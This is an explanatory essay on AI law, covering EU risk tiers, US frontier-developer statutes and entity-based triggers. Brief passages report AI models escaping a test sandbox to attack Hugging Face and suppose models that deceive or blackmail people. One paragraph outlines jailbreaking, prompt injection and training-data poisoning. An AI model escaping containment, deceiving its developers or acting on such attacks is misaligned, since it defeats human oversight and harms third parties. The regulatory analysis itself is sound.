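# Risk-tier regulation and obligations on powerful AI developers

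## How a law decides which AI companies it binds

Laws written specifically for artificial intelligence date from the 2020s, and legislators disagree about whom they should bind. The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, mostly sorts AI by what people use it for. A company selling software that screens job applicants has heavy duties, while a studio that uses AI in a video game has almost none. The 2025 and 2026 laws in California, New York and Illinois instead apply to the handful of companies that train the most capable models, whatever customers later do with them.

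There are four positions on which AI companies a law should bind. Defenders of risk tiers (legal categories of AI uses, from banned to unregulated) want duties to rise with the harm each use could do. Advocates of developer duties would focus on the few companies working at the frontier (at or near the highest capability yet reached), because they expect the most serious dangers to start there. People who favour combining the two would bind both the company that builds a model and the organisation that deploys it, each for what it controls. Proponents of the limits-first position argue that governments must constrain powerful systems before anyone can assure safety or rights.

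### A tool that summarises doctors' notes

Suppose a software company sells a tool that summarises doctors' notes. The company built it by adapting an AI model licensed from a large developer instead of training its own. The model is general-purpose, meaning that it can do many kinds of task and that other firms can build it into their own products. A hospital buys the tool, and its doctors read the summaries.

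*Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?*, from Fast Company Middle East, gives this example and divides the safety work between the two firms that built the product. The large developer makes the choices about training, general testing, safeguards and documentation. The software company decides how to validate the tool in a clinic, how to train the model further for medical text, when a person must review the output and how to watch for errors. Neither can easily do the other's share, because the developer cannot foresee every clinical use and the software company has trouble finding weaknesses that came with the model.

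The hospital is the deployer, meaning the organisation that uses the AI. The other two are developers, one of a model and the other of a finished system. EU law calls both of them providers. The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines a provider as anyone who develops an AI system or a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under their own name.

### Trigger and substance

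Anyone drafting an AI law has to decide on its trigger and its substance. The trigger is the fact that brings a company or a system under the law, such as a system's purpose, the amount of computing used or a company's revenue. The substance is what the company must then do, such as test, publish, report, keep records or submit to an audit. People often confuse the two. Someone who wants to "regulate models" may mean that a model's size should decide which companies the law covers, or that the law should require tests on models, and they can want either one without the other.

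*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment think tank, compares three kinds of regulatory trigger. Use-based regulation starts from what people do with AI, model-based regulation from properties of the model, and entity-based regulation from properties of the company that builds it.

**Use-based triggers.** The notes tool may be covered by this kind of trigger because it is for medicine. The AI Act's strictest category short of a ban is the high-risk system. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describe two routes into this category. A system can qualify because its use appears on a list of sensitive uses. It can also qualify if it is a product covered by existing EU safety law, or a safety component of one, and that law requires an outside body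 to assess the product. The second route is more likely for the notes tool, so its classification depends on whether it is a medical device and, if so, of what class. Makers of some devices in the lowest class, Class I, can certify their own products, but makers of devices in Class IIa and above need an outside assessor.

Sweden's Medical Products Agency recently considered a similar case when it inspected a Tandem Health tool that listens to consultations and drafts the clinical note. *MDR Class I is not enough for an AI medical scribe* (2026), the company's own account of the preliminary findings, reports that Tandem had put the product in Class I and that the agency placed it in at least Class IIa, because clinicians rely on the finished notes for later decisions about the patient. Tandem obtained the higher certification in May 2026. But another Tandem page, *EU MDR classification*, lists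 software that turns a consultation into a structured note for a clinician's review among the tools that generally are not medical devices, which suggests that the line is hard to find.

The agency's reasoning probably also applies to summaries. If the next doctor treats the patient based on the summary, the tool is likely to be a Class IIa device and therefore high-risk. The same tool, with identical code and the same model, is likely to be neither if a clerk uses the summary only to prepare a bill.

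If the tool is high-risk, most of the duties fall on the software company that built it. The rules are "use-based" only in the sense that the tool's use triggers them. As the provider, the company must manage risks, control the quality of its data and meet standards of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. *Global Approaches to Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Coringrato, 2025) describes these duties as applying before the product reaches users. The hospital, as deployer, has lighter duties over how it uses the tool. The large developer has no high-risk duties for this product because it did not build or sell the notes tool, but it has separate duties under the Act's rules for general-purpose models.

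The roles can also shift, for example if the hospital skips the software company and has its doctors paste notes into a general chatbot. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) argues that the user of such a multi-purpose tool sets the "intended purpose" on which the Act's categories depend. On that reading, a hospital that chose a high-risk use could take on a provider's duties itself.

**Model-based triggers.** A law of this kind would apply based on the model underneath the tool, not the hospital using it. Legislators have mostly chosen to measure training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train the model. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, a single step such as one multiplication. Training compute is a total, not a speed. The usual American threshold is 10^26 operations, a one followed by 26 zeros. A chip that performs a thousand trillion operations a second would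 need about 3,200 years to reach it, and 100,000 such chips running without pause would need a little under twelve days.

The training-compute threshold is a proxy for danger, not the point where danger begins. Toner and Fist, who ran workshops on the question for two Washington research centres, give three reasons for using it. Training compute correlates closely with capability among models of a given type, regulators can define and check it fairly easily, and the threshold automatically excludes small firms because training runs on this scale cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars. They doubted that compute would be enough on its own for long, and their participants also suggested considering scores on capability tests, the money spent or energy used on development, and how widely society has come to use a model.

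California's Senate Bill 1047 of 2024, which never became law, is the standard American example. It would have covered models that took more than 10^26 operations to train and, after an amendment, at least $100 million worth of compute. If the model beneath the notes tool met both thresholds, the bill would have bound the large developer but not the software company or the hospital. The developer would have had to plan against "critical harms", meaning mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage. A summary that leaves out a patient's penicillin allergy could kill someone, but a single death would fall far short of that definition. This gap comes from the duties the bill imposed, since a legislature could also attach duties about medical accuracy to a compute threshold. The sponsors of the frontier bills were concerned with other dangers.

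**Entity-based triggers.** Ball and Ramakrishnan would base the trigger on the company instead. Their sample wording covers any entity that spent more than $1 billion on research and development of broadly capable AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. If the notes tool runs on one of the developer's smaller, cheaper models, a compute trigger may miss that model, but a spending trigger still covers the company. It also covers company practices that are not features of any model, such as how the developer guards a valuable algorithm against theft or whether it vets employees who could sabotage its safety systems. The software company would not be covered unless it became enormous, nor would the hospital, because it spends its money on patients.

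### Laws that mix triggers

The statutes now in force fit these three types only loosely. *California SB 53* (2025) combines a compute test for models with a revenue test for companies. A company becomes a "frontier developer" by training, or starting to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations, including those used in later fine-tuning. It is a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates also had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. Large frontier developers must publish and follow a safety framework, a document stating how they assess severe risks, what they do about them and who decides. A company that meets only the compute test has the lighter duty of publishing a transparency report, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly.

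Much of the law's substance then concerns the company's internal governance, its protection of unreleased models against theft, and the risks of using its own models in-house. Ball and Ramakrishnan discuss such designs, in which a model brings a company under the law but the duties cover the company's wider activities, as a sensible intermediate step towards a fully entity-based trigger.

SB 53 covers the large developer if any of its models crosses the compute line, even if the notes tool runs on a smaller one, but the developer's framework has to address only the models above the line. The law does not cover the software company, even if it fine-tunes a model above the line, because the definition of a frontier developer depends on the computing power the company itself used or intends to use. A hospital group with billions in revenue has no obligations under the law, because revenue matters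 only for companies that already meet the compute test.

The laws also begin to apply at different stages of development. The text of the AI Act in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) excludes research, testing and development before a system or model goes on the market or into service, except for tests in real-world conditions. Under SB 53, a company can become a frontier developer when it begins a training run.

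### Rules before harm and liability after it

Except for one part of SB 1047, all the duties described so far apply before anything has gone wrong. Lawyers call such rules *ex ante*. If the notes tool is high-risk and the software company skips its risk assessment, the company breaks the law even if every summary is perfect and no patient is harmed.

Liability begins with an injury, so it needs no compute threshold or list of uses to bring a company to court. The family of the patient with the penicillin allergy could try to sue the hospital, the software company and the large developer together. In a negligence case, the court would ask whether each defendant took reasonable care. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that American common law already imposes a duty of reasonable care, so a company that no AI statute covers can still face legal risk.

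SB 1047 would have required developers to file safety plans in advance and allowed the state's attorney general to seek damages if a developer's lack of reasonable care led to a critical harm. SB 53 also has civil penalties, but they punish violations of the statute, such as failing to publish a required document, and do not compensate anyone for an injury.

### From the 2021 proposal to the laws of 2026

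The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021 as a law about uses of AI. The first draft did not cover general-purpose models, according to the commentary *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*; legislators added them as generative AI spread, after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. The Act that the EU adopted in 2024 therefore includes rules for models in a law designed to regulate uses.

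California's legislature passed SB 1047 the same year, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September. According to an earlier analysis by the California State Assembly, he objected partly because the bill covered models based on their cost and size, regardless of whether anyone was using them in risky settings. Newsom convened a group of experts, and in September 2025 he signed the narrower SB 53. New York followed that December with its RAISE Act.

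Illinois passed the third of these laws, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. Dougherty's *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026) describes it as building on the other two. It uses the same $500 million revenue threshold for its heaviest duties (Greenberg Traurig, *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, 2026). It is also the first of the three to require independent audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

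Two days after that signing, the EU amended its own Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). Industry associations had lobbied to take medical devices out of the Act's main high-risk regime and have them regulated under device law alone. That effort failed, according to Taylor Wessing's *Update AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk*, but the associations did get more time. The high-risk duties for AI in regulated products, which would include a Class IIa notes tool, now start on 2 August 2028, a year later than the Act of 2024 had set. MedTech Europe's *AI Digital Health Newsletter* (2026) lists this delay among the trade body's key recommendations.

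## The case for rules graded by the risk of each use

Defenders of risk tiers start from cases like the notes tool, where the same mistake can kill a patient in a clinic but only delay a payment in a billing office. The harm an AI system can do depends on what people use it to decide, whom the decision affects and whether anyone checks the output first, and none of these is a property of the code. A law based only on the model would have to treat both uses alike, so it would be too strict for the billing office or too lax for the clinic.

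If harm varies this much between uses, the argument goes, duties should vary with it. As Ebers (2024) puts it in *Truly Risk-based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, "the higher the risk, the stricter the rules." Lawyers call this proportionality, and in the EU it is a constitutional rule. The Treaty on European Union bars the EU from doing more than its objectives require, and Recital 26 of the AI Act calls for rules that match the intensity and scope of the risks.

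The Act defines risk as the combination of a harm's probability and its severity. A spam filter may lose a genuine email every week, but the loss is usually trivial. A system that wrongly stops the benefits of one family in a thousand fails far less often, but each failure does much more damage.

Supporters of risk-graded rules don't expect them to remove all harm. Teichmann's *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* compares the Act to a principle from safety engineering, that risks should be as low as reasonably practicable. Under this principle, nobody may run intolerable risks, and some risks are too small to be worth regulating. For risks in between, a company must keep reducing the risk until the burden of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit, and society accepts the risk that remains.

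Defenders of risk tiers want the law to leave most AI alone because regulators have few staff, and time spent inspecting a video game is taken from inspecting a system that decides who gets a loan. Ebers adds that rules about uses can outlast changes in technology. A rule about hiring decisions can apply to the scoring software of ten years ago and to a language model today, while a rule about a particular technique needs rewriting when the technique changes.

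Another argument for grading rules by use concerns who knows what. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026), a study that Microsoft helped to fund, finds the same split across AI supply chains as with the notes tool, with professional users understanding the setting and developers knowing the model's flaws. The AI Act addresses this by putting most of its high-risk duties on the company that builds the finished system for a stated purpose, which ought to know something about both the setting and the flaws.

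### The four tiers

One employer's software can fall into all four of the Act's tiers. Using AI to infer candidates' emotions from their faces during interviews is probably illegal. An AI tool that ranks their CVs is high-risk. If a chatbot answers applicants' questions, they must be told that it is a chatbot. The Act imposes no special duties for the spam filter on the recruitment inbox.

Article 5 bans AI that uses manipulative techniques to cause significant harm, AI that exploits people's age, disability or poverty, and social scoring that leads to unjustified treatment. It also bans using AI to predict from profiling alone that a person will commit a crime, to build face-recognition databases by scraping images indiscriminately, or to sort people by biometric data to deduce traits such as race or sexual orientation. Emotion recognition at work and in education is illegal except for medical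 or safety reasons. Police may not use live face recognition in public places except in narrow cases such as searching for a missing person or averting a terrorist attack.

Most of these bans have applied since February 2025. Teichmann describes them as precautionary, because the EU prohibited the practices before it had proof of how much harm they would do.

On 2 December 2026, a further ban took effect on AI that makes child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. A person or company using an image generator breaks the ban only by making such material with it, but the provider can break it without intending that use. This happens if the system's design, training or capabilities make such images a foreseeable and reproducible result and the system lacks reasonable safeguards. The European Union gives data cleaning, refusal training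 and content filters as examples of safeguards. The ban stretches the idea of a use-based rule, because a general image generator without reasonable safeguards can fall into the top risk tier for what it is able to produce.

The first route into the high-risk tier covers the kinds of product listed in Annex I, such as lifts, toys and medical devices, along with their safety components.

The 2026 amendments, known as the Digital Omnibus, narrowed the meaning of "safety component". AI that serves only convenience, efficiency or user assistance no longer counts, unless its failure would endanger someone. In a lift, for example, software that stops the doors closing on a passenger would count, but software that shortens the wait normally would not. The Omnibus also moved machinery to the part of Annex I that already covered cars and aircraft, where AI requirements apply through each sector's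 own law instead of directly through the Act.

The second route is Annex III, a list of sensitive uses in eight areas:

- biometrics
- critical infrastructure
- education and vocational training
- employment and the management of workers
- essential public and private services, including credit
- law enforcement
- migration, asylum and border control
- the courts and democratic processes

A system in one of these areas is high-risk only if it is intended for a purpose the annex lists. For employment, the annex covers AI for recruiting or selecting people, including placing targeted job advertisements, filtering applications and evaluating candidates. It also covers AI for making decisions on promotion and dismissal, allocating tasks based on behaviour or personal traits, and monitoring performance. The Commission can add, change or remove listed uses without a new act of parliament.

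Article 6(3) then lets some listed systems out. As the European Commission's *Article 6* page sets out, the provider has to conclude that the system poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights, and the system must meet at least one of four conditions. The hiring examples here are illustrations:

- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as converting CVs into a single format.
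- It improves something a person has already finished, such as the wording of an interview report.
- It looks for patterns in past human decisions, or departures from them, and does not replace or influence the earlier assessment without proper human review. A tool that flags an unusually harsh recruiter might qualify.
- It does preparatory work for an assessment, such as translating applications before a recruiter reads them.

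These conditions never exempt a system that profiles people, which is always high-risk if its use is on the list. Profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate someone, for instance to predict their performance at work, which is more or less what a CV-ranking tool does. The exemption therefore mostly covers software for minor tasks around a hiring decision.

A provider that relies on the exemption decides for itself whether it qualifies. It must write down its assessment before selling the system, show it to the authorities if they ask, and register the system in an EU database. The Omnibus kept the registration requirement but removed the short summary of the provider's reasons from the entry. That saves very little work and makes doubtful claims harder for outsiders to spot.

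Article 50 sets transparency duties for AI that might deceive people. Providers must design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with a machine, unless this is obvious. They must also mark synthetic audio, images, video and text as artificially generated. Anyone who publishes a deepfake must disclose that it is artificial, with lighter rules for art and satire. These duties began on 2 August 2026, but providers of generative systems already on the market had until 2 December to add the markings.

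The Act sets no specific requirements for the remaining uses, which Teichmann describes as the vast majority. Other laws still apply to them, and providers and deployers have a general duty to support their staff's understanding of AI. The Omnibus softened that duty too, so companies no longer have to ensure that their staff have a sufficient level of knowledge. The Act's duties on general-purpose models are separate from the four tiers.

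### What the law asks of a hiring tool

Suppose a company sells software that reads job applications, scores them and gives the employer a ranked list. This use is listed in Annex III of the EU AI Act, and the software profiles people, so it is high-risk. The company, as the provider, must do most of the work to comply.

The provider starts with risk management under Article 9, which continues as long as the product is in use. It has to identify the foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, reduce them and test whether the measures work. One risk is that the software learns from past hiring to mark down people with gaps in their careers, many of them mothers. The provider must also plan for foreseeable misuse, such as an employer automatically rejecting everyone below a certain score when the software was designed on the assumption that a recruiter would read each application.

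The Act requires any remaining risk to be "acceptable" but does not set a numerical limit. Teichmann asks how much bias or intrusion on privacy could count as acceptable, and expects developers, standards bodies and regulators to work out the answer over time. This is a large gap for a hiring tool, because a provider that has halved the difference in scores between two ethnic groups may not know whether it has done enough.

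Article 10 requires the data used to train and test the software to be relevant, sufficiently representative of the people it will score and, as far as possible, free of errors. The provider must also look for bias and correct it, but finding out whether a tool disadvantages disabled applicants usually requires sensitive data on who is disabled. The Omnibus restates a legal basis for using such data. The provider may use it only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. The provider may not pass it to anyone else and must delete it once the bias has been corrected.

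The next group of duties lets people inspect and supervise the tool. Under Articles 11 to 13, the provider must write technical documentation showing how the tool complies, build in automatic logging, and give the employer instructions that explain the tool's accuracy and limits. Article 14 requires a design that people can oversee. A recruiter must be able to understand the tool's weaknesses, resist the habit of trusting it, overrule a ranking and stop the tool. Article 15 requires appropriate levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

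The provider also needs a quality management system under Article 17, with written procedures and named people responsible for all of this. Smaller firms can use a simpler system and a shorter form for the technical documentation.

The provider of a hiring tool then carries out its own conformity assessment to check that the system meets the requirements. Among the uses in Annex III, only biometric systems can require assessment by an outside body. After the assessment, the provider signs a declaration of conformity, attaches the CE mark also used on toys and kettles, and registers the tool in the EU database.

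Technical standards are meant to make this self-assessment less subjective. If a provider follows an official European standard, the authorities presume that it complies with the requirements the standard covers, according to the commentary *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*. Without such standards, each provider has to decide for itself what "sufficiently representative" means, and the regulator may disagree.

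After the sale, the provider must monitor how the tool performs, fix or withdraw it if it stops complying, and report serious incidents, normally within 15 days. A serious incident can be a death, an injury or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, so a provider that discovered its tool had unlawfully screened out older applicants might have to report it.

The employer's duties are lighter. The law firm Freshfields lists the main ones as appointing competent people to oversee the tool, making sure any input data the employer controls is relevant and representative, and keeping the logs for at least six months. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, an employer must also tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system on them.

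Job applicants have some protection. Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on deployers* lists a duty to tell people when a high-risk system is used in decisions about them. According to the Austrian regulator RTR's *Deployer obligations* page, an applicant rejected on the basis of the ranking can also ask for a clear explanation of the tool's role and the main elements of the decision. Public authorities must assess the effect on fundamental rights before they use such a tool, but ordinary private employers do not have to.

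The maximum fine for breaching the high-risk duties is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The maximum rises to €35 million or 7% for banned practices and falls to €7.5 million or 1% for giving the authorities misleading information. For small and medium-sized firms, the lower of the two figures applies instead. The Omnibus extended this concession to "small mid-caps", companies that have just outgrown the small-business category, but not for banned practices. For a small mid-cap with €100 million in turnover, the maximum fine for breaching the high-risk duties fell from €15 million to €3 million.

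### The postponement

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to apply to Annex III uses from 2 August 2026, but the Omnibus, which came into force on 27 July, delayed them. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses, including hiring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

The European Union said it moved the date because standards and guidance were not ready and member states had been slow to set up the authorities that would supervise companies. It argued that keeping the old date would have raised costs without good reason. The Commission itself missed Article 6's deadline of 2 February 2026 for guidelines on which systems are high-risk, and did not publish even drafts until May. Gowling WLG's *Commission publishes draft guidelines on identifying high-risk AI systems under Article 6* (2026) notes that consultation ran until 23 June and that even the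 final guidelines will not be binding in themselves.

The delay matters more than the dates suggest because the Act largely exempts systems already on the market. If a company first sells its hiring tool in November 2027, it can keep selling that version to private employers indefinitely without meeting the high-risk duties, unless it significantly changes the design. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design has not changed. Software companies update their products often, so many tools will probably lose the exemption before long. But the rule gives providers a reason to launch early and then leave a flawed design alone.

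Supporters of risk tiers can fairly reply that the EU kept the tiers and nearly all the duties within them, and added a ban. The postponement is evidence that this kind of law is hard to administer. It requires workable standards for hiring, policing, credit and medical devices, and inspectors who understand each field.

### Whether the tiers follow risk

Ebers thinks risk-based regulation is the right approach but that the AI Act often fails to follow it. His paper received financial support from CCIA Europe, a technology trade association, but its arguments do not depend on that funding.

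He objects mainly that the Act fixes its categories in advance. Legislators decided which typical uses are dangerous, and the heavy duties apply without anyone having to assess the danger of a particular system. Annex III can therefore cover a tool that finds duplicate records or tidies up language, just because someone uses it in a listed area. The tool may qualify for the exemption, but the provider has to justify and document this. A robot that chats every day with elderly people in care may fall outside the high-risk tier because it is not a medical device, even though it could affect their mental health. A small difference in classification can thus determine whether a system is subject to many duties or almost none.

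Ebers also objects to the evidence behind the list. When the Commission proposed the Act, it acknowledged that robust evidence of harm from AI was scarce. It relied heavily on a public consultation with closed questions and suggested answers, and then departed from some of the results. Parliament and the member states later added more uses with little explanation. Ebers concludes that the categories are a political compromise and "largely arbitrary".

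Ebers also says the AI Act neglects the benefits of AI. Some medical AI is more accurate than the alternatives but so complex that nobody can fully explain its results. EU device law lets a manufacturer argue that the benefit to patients outweighs that risk. It is unclear whether the AI Act allows the same argument. Ebers also thinks the rules for general-purpose models do not belong in a risk-based law, and he objects to weighing fundamental rights as if they were risks.

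The best defence of fixed categories is that companies can tell in advance which rules apply to them. A start-up planning a CV-ranking tool knows before it writes any code that the product will be high-risk. If the rules depended on each system's actual danger, every provider would need to carry out a risk assessment to find out whether the law required one, and a regulator would have to check the answers. Article 6(3) already allows some case-by-case judgement, which creates the uncertainty and paperwork that Ebers dislikes.

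Ebers's criticism of how the AI Act treats benefits is only partly right. Teichmann reads the high-risk tier as a judgement that these uses are worth having if providers control the risks, since the EU could have banned them. The Commission must also consider the likely benefits when it changes the list of high-risk uses. Ebers knows this, but wants regulators to weigh benefits against risks in a separate test, instead of treating benefits as one factor among many.

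The criticism of the evidence is harder to answer. A legislature that waited for good statistics on hiring software might wait forever, because nobody had to collect them. Registration and incident reports should eventually supply some, so postponing the duties also postpones some of the evidence that could correct the categories. This supports adopting a provisional list and revising it, but it does not explain why the particular uses on the list are there.

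Ebers believes that the Commission can fix most of the problems without a new law, by issuing guidelines and using its powers to amend the list. He also points out that many of the duties leave room for judgement. For example, human oversight must match the system's risks and autonomy, so a simple, predictable program doesn't need the same controls as one that keeps learning. Ebers also complains that the Act duplicates existing product law, and the Omnibus has since partly addressed this complaint. By August 2027 the Commission must specify where it will relax AI Act duties because a product's own safety law already gives equal protection.

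### How far a use rule reaches

American states that tried to regulate AI by use mostly focused on decisions made with it. Colorado's Senate Bill 24-205, passed in 2024, covered AI that was a substantial factor in "consequential" decisions, such as those about jobs, loans, housing, insurance and healthcare. Developers and deployers had to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. Deployers also had to run a risk management programme, assess the impact of their systems, notify the people affected, explain unfavourable decisions and offer an appeal, with human review where feasible.

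Colorado's act never took effect, so it did not test this approach. Legislators postponed its start from February to the end of June 2026, then replaced it with SB 26-189 in May. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, also sued over the state's rules.

Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that laws of this type reach much further than their sponsors intend. Their example is House Bill 1709, which Texas legislators seriously considered until mid-March 2025. Bills in at least a dozen states shared its basic framework. The Texas bill would have required risk management plans and impact assessments for AI that makes decisions with a "material impact" on someone's access to services or opportunities, or on the terms they get. It defined "decision" so broadly that it covered small choices along the way as well as the final one.

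They give the example of a small business that advertises a job on social media. The platform's algorithm decides who sees the advertisement, which affects who can apply. Because employment counts as high-risk, the business would plausibly have to write an impact assessment and a risk management plan for the post. It might have to do the same if it asked a language model to help draft the job description. A court might well reject this reading as absurd, but the employer would be relying on the court to do so.

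Ball and Ramakrishnan worry most about the effect on ordinary companies. A firm that buys AI would have to answer technical questions that even specialists find difficult, so it might not buy any, or its senior managers might take control of every AI project to limit the legal risk. They draw on the researcher Jeffrey Ding, who argues that the economic gains from a general-purpose technology come mainly from its spread through the economy, and that it spreads better when many people are free to experiment.

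By their own description, the bill's duties on users of AI applied only to corporations that the federal Small Business Administration did not class as small businesses, so the small employer in the example would apparently have been exempt. The point about the definition still holds, because a larger company could have faced the same problem, but the burden would have fallen on firms better able to handle it.

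The EU's AI Act shows that a legislature can draft a use rule more tightly. Annex III mentions targeted job advertisements, so the scenario is plausible in the EU, but the Act classifies a system by the purpose its provider intended. A recruitment company's ad-targeting tool is on the list, while a social network's ordinary feed that happens to carry a job post probably is not. The targeting tool's provider would handle the risk management and documentation, and the employer would have the lighter duties of a deployer. Drafting a job description does not select anyone, and even if it counted as recruitment, the exemption for preparatory tasks might cover it.

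Grading rules by use works less well for general chatbots, which have no single intended purpose. If the user sets the purpose, as DLA Piper argues, an employer that pastes fifty CVs into a chatbot and asks for the best five may have turned it into a high-risk system without noticing. That seems right for the applicants, since the ranking affects them in the same way whatever software produced it. But it puts a provider's duties on a company that did not build the system and cannot inspect it.

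Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that impact assessments could be reasonable when a bank or insurer uses AI to decide on loans or claims, but they set such specialised systems aside to focus on the most advanced general-purpose AI. Their dispute with defenders of risk tiers over a CV-ranking tool is therefore mostly about how the rules are drafted. They disagree more deeply about general-purpose AI, because a list of risky uses requires legislators to foresee how people will use such AI, and Ball and Ramakrishnan doubt that anyone can.

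## The case for duties on the largest developers

Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that the law should start with the companies that build general-purpose AI, because legislators can't foresee how people will use it. They expect rules about uses and models to still play a role in governing frontier AI, but a smaller one.

They think such a law should at first aim mainly to get better information from the companies that have it, because experts disagree about how dangerous frontier AI is and how to measure the danger. A law that applied only once a model showed some dangerous trait, such as a tendency to deceive its developer, would serve this aim poorly, because a company could stay outside the law by not looking for the trait.

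### Risks that come from the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan start by claiming that some of the worst failures at a frontier developer would not be faults in any one model. Suppose the large developer behind the notes tool discovers a much better way to train AI but guards it badly, and a foreign government steals the method and builds powerful models of its own. Every model the developer has released may be safe, so if the law only required tests on models, those tests would not reveal the problem. They would also not reveal an employee sabotaging the company's safety systems, or managers secretly abolishing the internal checks meant to catch that employee.

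Models could also pose a serious risk in combination that none of them poses alone. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a developer with a very capable autonomous agent that lacks dangerous biological knowledge, and a much weaker model that has some. Developers also divide hard tasks among many models running in parallel, and Ball and Ramakrishnan see no reason to assume that a hundred small models are safer than one large one just because each took less computing power to train.

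A company may also use a powerful model without selling it. It could have the model trade on financial markets, where the danger would depend partly on the staff, strategies and other software around it. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that a law regulating how AI is used could cover trading. But a developer might use a model to build its successors or monitor the company's security. If that model had aims the developer did not intend, the fault could spread to much of what the company made afterwards.

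In 2025, the risk of serious harm starting inside an AI developer was mostly hypothetical. *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process* (MacCarthy and Beier, 2026) describes a case from the summer of 2026, when OpenAI tested unreleased models on cybersecurity tasks. The models broke out of the closed computing environment meant to hold them, reached the open internet and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. No customer had misused the models, so the episode supports the claim that the risk is real. It doesn't settle whether duties should depend on a company's size, since a law could regulate dangerous tests no matter who runs them.

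### Faults that users cannot find

A doctor can check an AI-written summary against the original notes, but can't tell whether training has given the underlying model a tendency to deceive people in situations that nobody tested. Ball and Ramakrishnan think such dangerous tendencies would usually form during training, where users have little chance of detecting or correcting them. The user might even be the victim, and a law that put the duties on someone the AI system could blackmail would make little sense.

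*From Turing to Tomorrow*, a study of British AI policy (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025), adds that developers have better remedies than their customers. A developer can change the training data or teach the model to refuse harmful requests. Customers who use the model through the developer's own service can do neither, though a firm that downloads a model can retrain it.

The point about users supports duties on developers in general. A small developer's customers cannot see inside its models either, so Ball and Ramakrishnan need another reason to single out the largest firms.

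### A short and fairly stable list

Supporters of duties on the largest developers argue that only about five to ten American companies build frontier systems, at a cost of hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. Governments have few people who understand the technology, and they could concentrate on this handful of firms. The list of firms should also change more slowly than the models, and legislators without a technical background can understand how much a company spends more easily than how it trains its AI.

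Earlier arguments for focusing on big companies relied more on computing power. As Caputo (2025) describes them, regulators could see who was planning a very large training run, roughly predict what the model would be able to do, and put the burden on companies able to bear it. Caputo warns that this works only while developers improve their models mainly by scaling up pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Ball and Ramakrishnan have similar doubts about compute thresholds. A test based on total spending would still work if developers changed methods, provided the new method was also expensive.

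Companies can change quickly too. *What Counts as an AI Startup?*, by Guido Appenzeller and Matt Perault of a16z, a venture capital firm that invests in AI start-ups, mentions a company that reached annualised revenue of $500 million in about 15 months with few employees. A list of frontier developers might therefore need revising every year, though that is still much less often than developers change their models.

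### Banks and drugs

American law regulates medicines mainly drug by drug, but it regulates many financial companies as whole firms, and a bank's duties depend partly on its size. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Governor Newsom commissioned after vetoing SB 1047, gives the example of banks with at least $250 billion in assets, which face closer scrutiny from the Federal Reserve.

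Ball and Ramakrishnan attribute the difference to how the risk arises. Once a drug has left the factory, its maker can rarely make it more dangerous. A bank provides its service continuously, and a failure in its internal processes can turn a safe financial product into a risky one overnight. Developing a drug also takes years and follows much the same steps each time, so regulators can write detailed rules for it, whereas frontier AI has no such settled process.

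They think a widely used AI system is more like the bank's product. Attackers keep finding new prompts that get around a model's safeguards, a practice known as jailbreaking. They can also hide instructions in a web page so that an AI agent reading it acts against its user, or plant material in the training data that makes a model misbehave when a certain signal later appears in its input. A model that passed all its tests at release can still be vulnerable to an attack invented the next month, so its safety depends on the developer continuing to monitor and repair it.

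Size also matters because one fault could disrupt hospitals, banks and government offices all at once if they all rely on the same few models. Ritchie and colleagues also compare this danger to the one posed by the largest banks, though they call it the more speculative part of their case.

The comparison with bank supervision gives a good reason to keep supervising developers after a model's release, but it is less helpful on what to measure. Bank supervisors can count a bank's assets and losses, but nobody has an agreed measure of how dangerous an AI developer is. Even the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, accepts that frontier risks are real and that existing government bodies are poorly equipped to evaluate them.

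One response is to borrow another institution from finance, the self-regulatory organisation. In the American securities industry, FINRA writes rules for its members and enforces them under government supervision. According to Lawfare, a website on law and national security, executive branch officials are considering a similar body for AI. Its rules would bind all frontier developers, who could appeal to the supervising agency and then to the federal courts. Critics expect the industry to capture such a body, or the body to stifle the industry. Capture looks like the greater danger, because FINRA oversees thousands of firms while an AI body might have fewer than ten members.

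### A spending test and regular reports

The sample trigger of $1 billion a year counts only spending on research aimed at models that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks about as well as a typical person, or better. A carmaker that spent $2 billion on self-driving software would probably not be covered. Ball and Ramakrishnan offer the $1 billion figure as an illustration, and say a legislature could instead count only spending on computing power, or combine a spending test with a test of the company's models.

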